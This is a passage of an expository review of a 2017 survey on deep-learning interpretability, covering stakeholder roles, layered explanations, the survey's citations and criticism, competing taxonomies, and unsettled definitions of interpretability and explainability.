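| Role | In the loan example | What the role requires |
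|---|---|---|
| Creators | The developers and the company that owns the system | Explanation and transparency |
| Operators | Staff who deal with applicants | Explanation, and transparency if they need it to make good queries |
| Executors | Senior staff who determine how the lender decides | Explanation |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Explanation, and sometimes transparency |
| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants whose data the developers used for training | Transparency |
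| Examiners | Regulators and ombudsmen | Explanation and transparency |

Data-subjects are the only people who need transparency but not explanations of particular outputs. They don't see the system's outputs, but they may want to know how it uses their data. One person can have several roles. The user of a route-planning app, for instance, operates it, decides which route to take and is affected by the result.

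People in different roles may have conflicting interests. A loan applicant who understands the system well may be able to manipulate it, which the lender wants to prevent. In a military example, a person the system is trying to recognise would like to know how to avoid being recognised. It therefore isn't enough to ask how interpretable a system should be, because making it more interpretable to one person may harm another. Tomsett and colleagues call their model a first draft and offer it for discussion.

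The matching program might avoid the problem with service bundles by taking roles into account. An executor deciding whether to divert traffic mainly needs an explanation, so the program could offer the more accurate network. An engineer who wants to repair the system also needs transparency. Preece and colleagues did not build roles into the program, but they named the relationship between roles and types of interpretability as their immediate focus.

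### Who wants which kind of explanation?

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* replaces the six roles with four communities: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Preece and colleagues argue that developers and theorists tend to focus on transparency-based explanations, while users and ethicists value post-hoc ones.

Their argument relies on software engineering's distinction between verification, which means checking whether engineers built a system correctly, and validation, which means checking whether they built the right one. Developers and theorists care more about verification, so they want to examine the system's internal workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, so an explanation that relates its outputs to familiar things may serve them better.

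The history of AI gives this some support. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" from explicit rules and could fairly easily print out the steps that led to a conclusion. Even with full access to these steps, developers often found them hard to interpret, and users found them largely unintelligible because the system did not reason like a human expert.

Still, Preece and colleagues introduce the claim about the four communities with the words "at risk of overgeneralising, we assert", and they did not survey or test members of those communities. They also say that the literature barely represents users, which makes it hard to know what users value. Their own examples fit the claim poorly, since the popular tools they list for developers include LIME and influence functions, both of which they class as post-hoc.

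For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations, some of which did not yet use explanation tools. In those that did, the explanations went most often to machine learning engineers, who wanted to find faults in their models. The most common technique was to score the importance of each input feature, usually with Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Under Braines's classification, developers were therefore relying heavily on a post-hoc method.

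This counts against the idea that developers prefer transparency, but not decisively. Bhatt and colleagues focused on explanations of individual predictions, so they were less likely to hear about other ways of studying a model. They also found little evidence either way about the people affected by a model's decisions, because few organisations showed explanations to those people. The reasons included conflicts with experts' judgement, slow computation and the risk of revealing private data. Developers may also have little interest in explainability. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) found in 15 interviews at nine news organisations that teams rarely made it a priority.

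An explanation may not improve people's decisions, even when they want one. Braines cites an experiment in which help from an AI system improved people's decisions, but adding an explanation had no further effect. Braines suggests that a different style of explanation, or the chance to explore it interactively, might have changed the result.

### One explanation in three layers

Preece and colleagues propose a single explanation with three linked layers instead of choosing one kind of explanation for each community. They illustrate it with a system that identifies wildlife in photographs.

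- **Traceability** connects the explanation to the model's inner states. For a picture classified as "gorilla", this could be a saliency map of the input. It is mainly for developers and theorists.
- **Justification** relates the map to meaningful features, for instance by labelling the parts of the gorilla that it highlights. It is mainly for developers and users.
- **Assurance** addresses wider requirements, such as a policy that the system must not mistake people for gorillas. The explanation could include pictures of people that the system classified correctly. It is mainly for users and ethicists.

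The links are meant to keep the explanation from being purely an after-the-fact rationalisation. A user could read only the labels, while a developer could check them against the map.

The traffic system already had something like the first two layers, with a saliency map and a list of the cars in it. But LIME produced the map without using the network's internal states, so it fails the traceability requirement. Relevance propagation would meet that requirement, though any errors in its map would carry over into the labels. In the assurance layer, correctly classified pictures of people can't establish that the system will never mislabel a person, so an ethicist would also need to know how many pictures the developers tested and who was in them.

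## How later researchers used and judged the survey

### How often researchers cite it

The survey has far more citations than would be expected for a workshop paper. In April 2026, the University of Brescia's repository page for it showed 370, or about 42 a year since the workshop. That figure came from Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database of academic literature. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for academic papers, counted 279 in June 2026.

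The Crossref figure is probably lower because the two databases collect citations differently. New citations can't explain the difference, since the Crossref figure is the later of the two. Crossref relies on publishers to send it their papers' reference lists, and it counts only the entries it can match to the survey's identifier. Scopus compiles the lists itself from the journals and proceedings it covers, so when a publisher sends Crossref no list, only the Crossref count is lower.

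The Brescia page also lists 0 citations from Web of Science, probably because the repository failed to find the survey's record there. Scopus covers many journals that Web of Science leaves out, according to Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, but that could hardly explain the difference between 370 citations and none. The university says on the page that it has not validated the data.

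A great many authors have cited the survey, by either of the larger counts. Citation databases count passing mentions and detailed discussions alike, so these counts don't show whether those authors agreed with the survey or used its dimensions.

### What they cite it for

*Interpretable to Whom?*, by Tomsett and four colleagues, cites the survey as one of four references for the statement that many groups have developed techniques to make machine learning systems more interpretable, but doesn't discuss its content. All five researchers had also worked on the survey, so the citation isn't evidence of outside interest.

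An anonymous set of slides from March 2018, *Interpretability of Deep Learning*, cites the survey in defining its subject. The slides present two views of interpretability, transparency and the justification of predictions, and cite Lipton, the survey and the paper on LIME together without specifying which view comes from which source. The word "justification" is closer to the survey's August abstract, which uses the phrase "human-understandable justifications", than to Lipton's "post-hoc explanation". But the slides also describe LIME as a method for justifying predictions, so the word may have come from the LIME paper.

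In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a survey of surveys, Saeed and Omlin (2021) seem to take more from "Interpretability of deep learning models". They searched eight databases for surveys of explainable AI and left out any that didn't discuss open problems or research directions. Adding a few other papers gave them 58 works, only four of them from 2017. The six-page workshop paper could qualify because its authors had set out to look for gaps.

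Saeed and Omlin appear to credit the survey with several points about fairness. Developers may unintentionally build bias into a model, and an opaque model makes it harder to justify decisions with serious consequences. Researchers therefore need new data-mining techniques that take discrimination into account. They also need to make sure that any measure they use to compute fairness is itself fair.

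Another proposal is to develop ways to test whether an algorithm complies with a policy without revealing its owner's trade secrets. For instance, a regulator might submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. This would not require access to the model's weights, but it could reveal discrimination only in the kinds of cases the regulator thought to try.

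Saeed and Omlin also list a "Bayesian approach to interpretability" as a research direction, apparently citing only the survey. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to many possible values of a quantity instead of giving a single best estimate. A neural network whose weights are treated this way can indicate how uncertain its answers are. This would fit with the interest in uncertainty expressed in the August abstract, but a doctor who learns that an answer is uncertain still doesn't know which part of the scan caused the uncertainty.

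If Saeed and Omlin are in fact citing this survey, its gap analysis went well beyond explaining individual outputs. That scope would also explain why it cites work on fairness and accountability.

### Was its scope too limited?

The main published criticism comes from Fan and colleagues, who credit the survey with "in-depth perspectives" but fault its "limited scope". For example, they note that it cites only 49 references.

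The reference count is right, but it is a poor measure of scope for a six-page paper. The survey has about eight references a page, which leaves little room for more, and they cover many kinds of work with a few examples of each. The praise for depth is harder to reconcile with the paper's length, which allows only a brief discussion of each reference. Fan and colleagues mention the survey's use of Lipton's levels in the same sentence, so they may mean that it discusses the idea of interpretability in depth.

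In September 2020, Fan and colleagues searched Web of Science for articles on interpretable deep learning published between 2000 and 2019, and found that the number per year had grown exponentially. Much of the work they could cite, including Adebayo and colleagues' tests of saliency maps, did not exist at the time of the survey in August 2017.

Fan and colleagues were also making the case for their own review. In the same passage they criticise a review by Du and colleagues for covering only 40 papers, and two broader reviews for missing important work on neural networks. They say that earlier reviews lack their category for mathematical and physical analyses of networks. The 2017 survey may not have had such a category, but it cited theory of this kind, including the information bottleneck.

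Their criticism is still fair if a reader wants to find a suitable method. By 2020 that reader needed a longer, more recent list, however well the survey had covered the field in 2017.

### How other surveys divide the field

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) sort work on deep networks by what it explains. Some researchers explain a network's processing, meaning why a particular input leads to a particular output. Others explain its representations, meaning what information it contains. A third group builds networks that produce their own explanations. The split between processing and representations is close to the survey's split between input features and parameters.

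Gilpin and colleagues also offer a standard for judging explanations, which the survey's abstracts don't mention. An explanation should be interpretable, or simple enough for its user to understand, and complete, which means that it describes the system accurately and lets the user anticipate its behaviour in many situations. These aims conflict. A list of every operation that ResNet, an image network, performs to classify one picture would be complete, but it would contain about 10¹⁰ operations, too many for anyone to understand. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want researchers to assess how a method performs across the whole range from the simplest explanations to the most complete. LIME suits this kind of assessment because its user can trade simplicity against how closely the explanation fits the model, though only near one input.

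They also warn that judging explanations only by people's opinions may lead to persuasive systems instead of transparent ones, because people tend to prefer simple descriptions. The warning still applies in cancer imaging. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 studies and found that 193 had validated their explanations in some way. Of these, 104 relied mainly on the judgement of experts or users, and only 10 on quantitative measures. Even those measures mostly assessed the model's predictions, not the explanations.

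*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) does not cite the 2017 survey. It classifies methods by the problem they address, the type of black box and the explanation the user wants. This classification helps readers who already have a model and need a way to explain it, and it also covers models other than neural networks.

According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, Arrieta and colleagues' 2020 review keeps Lipton's three levels of transparency and divides post-hoc methods into six families: text, visual, local, example-based, simplification and feature relevance. Fan and colleagues found the same three levels in the 2017 survey, so a later paper could use them without having drawn on the survey.

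Reviewers can use the six families to classify large numbers of studies. Fotopoulos and colleagues used them in cancer imaging and found that 305 of 371 studies explained their models only post hoc, while 21 used models that were interpretable by design and 45 combined the two approaches. But the families overlap. LIME, for example, could count as local explanation, simplification or feature relevance. Fotopoulos and colleagues merged the local family into feature relevance.

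The idea that interpretability has several dimensions also appears outside the survey. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018), which doesn't cite the survey, describes explanations by their source, depth and scope. The source may be the decision process itself or an account constructed afterwards. The scope is "justification" if the explanation concerns particular decisions and "teaching" if it is meant to give a more general understanding of the system.

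Depth is the most useful addition to the division in the survey's abstracts. Suppose a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map, which Sheh and Monteath call an "attribute" explanation, can show which pixels mattered. A "model" explanation would also cover how training led the system to rely on those pixels, so it might help engineers predict where the system will make the same mistake. Koh and Liang's influence functions, which had no clear place in the survey's division, fit under "model" explanations.

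Such labels are also easy to mix up. In a passage about forensic investigations, Sheh and Monteath call "model" a scope and "justification" a depth, the reverse of their own definitions.

Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) likewise use three dimensions in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*. One is whether researchers passively interpret an existing network or actively change it to make it more interpretable. The others are the type of explanation and its focus, from a single input to the whole model. Two of the dimensions have ordered categories, so Zhang and colleagues can place papers in a three-dimensional chart and see where they cluster. They use the scheme to suggest directions for research, as the 2017 authors hoped to do with theirs. However, some regions of the chart may be empty because those combinations are impossible or not worth pursuing.

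### Have the terms settled?

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of ways to visualise networks, reported that researchers had no universally agreed definition of interpretability or explainability. Three years later, Saeed and Omlin found calls for more formal definitions, frameworks or measures in 23 of the 58 works they reviewed. In March 2026, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis wrote in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that AI researchers still had no formal definition of either term. They also considered the classification of methods unfinished.

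Some recent medical reviews share a working distinction between interpretability and explainability. Fotopoulos and colleagues define interpretability as a passive property of a model, the extent to which a person can directly understand how it gets from inputs to outputs. They define explainability as an active property, the ability to provide reasons or evidence for an output. By these definitions, a shallow decision tree is interpretable, while a deep network with a saliency map is explainable but not interpretable. Rahman and colleagues make a similar distinction. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia*, a 2026 review of deep learning on heart recordings, does too, and adds that explanations only partly remove a deep network's opacity.

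This usage conflicts with some of the earlier definitions. Gilpin and colleagues hold that every explainable model is interpretable, though not the reverse, which would make "explainable but not interpretable" a contradiction. Saeed and Omlin define interpretability as how much sense an explanation makes to its audience, given what that audience knows. Under their definition and Tomsett and colleagues' role-based definitions, a saliency map that a radiologist understands makes the network more interpretable to that radiologist. Under Fotopoulos and colleagues' definition it does not, because the network itself hasn't changed.

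Individual studies use the terms even more loosely. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that researchers often used "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Some called a model "transparent" because it was a simple decision tree, while others used the word for a deep network accompanied only by saliency maps. Because the team searched for papers containing these terms, their collection can't show how common each term is in the field, but it does show that not all researchers observe the distinction.

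Later researchers have kept the names of Lipton's three levels but have sometimes changed their meanings. Rahman and colleagues call a model algorithmically transparent only if training always reaches the same best solution. Fotopoulos and colleagues require only that the learning procedure be clear. A deep network with a fully documented training procedure could meet the second definition but fail the first if different starting weights led to different solutions.

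The meaning of simulatability has changed even more. Lipton asks whether a person could work through a model's calculations, but Fan and colleagues describe simulatability as understanding the whole model. Their example is a type of network that mathematicians can derive from a theory of interpolation. With thousands of units, such a network would still fit the theory, but nobody could work through it by hand. So when Fan and colleagues report that the 2017 survey follows Lipton's levels, they may mean their own broader version of simulatability.
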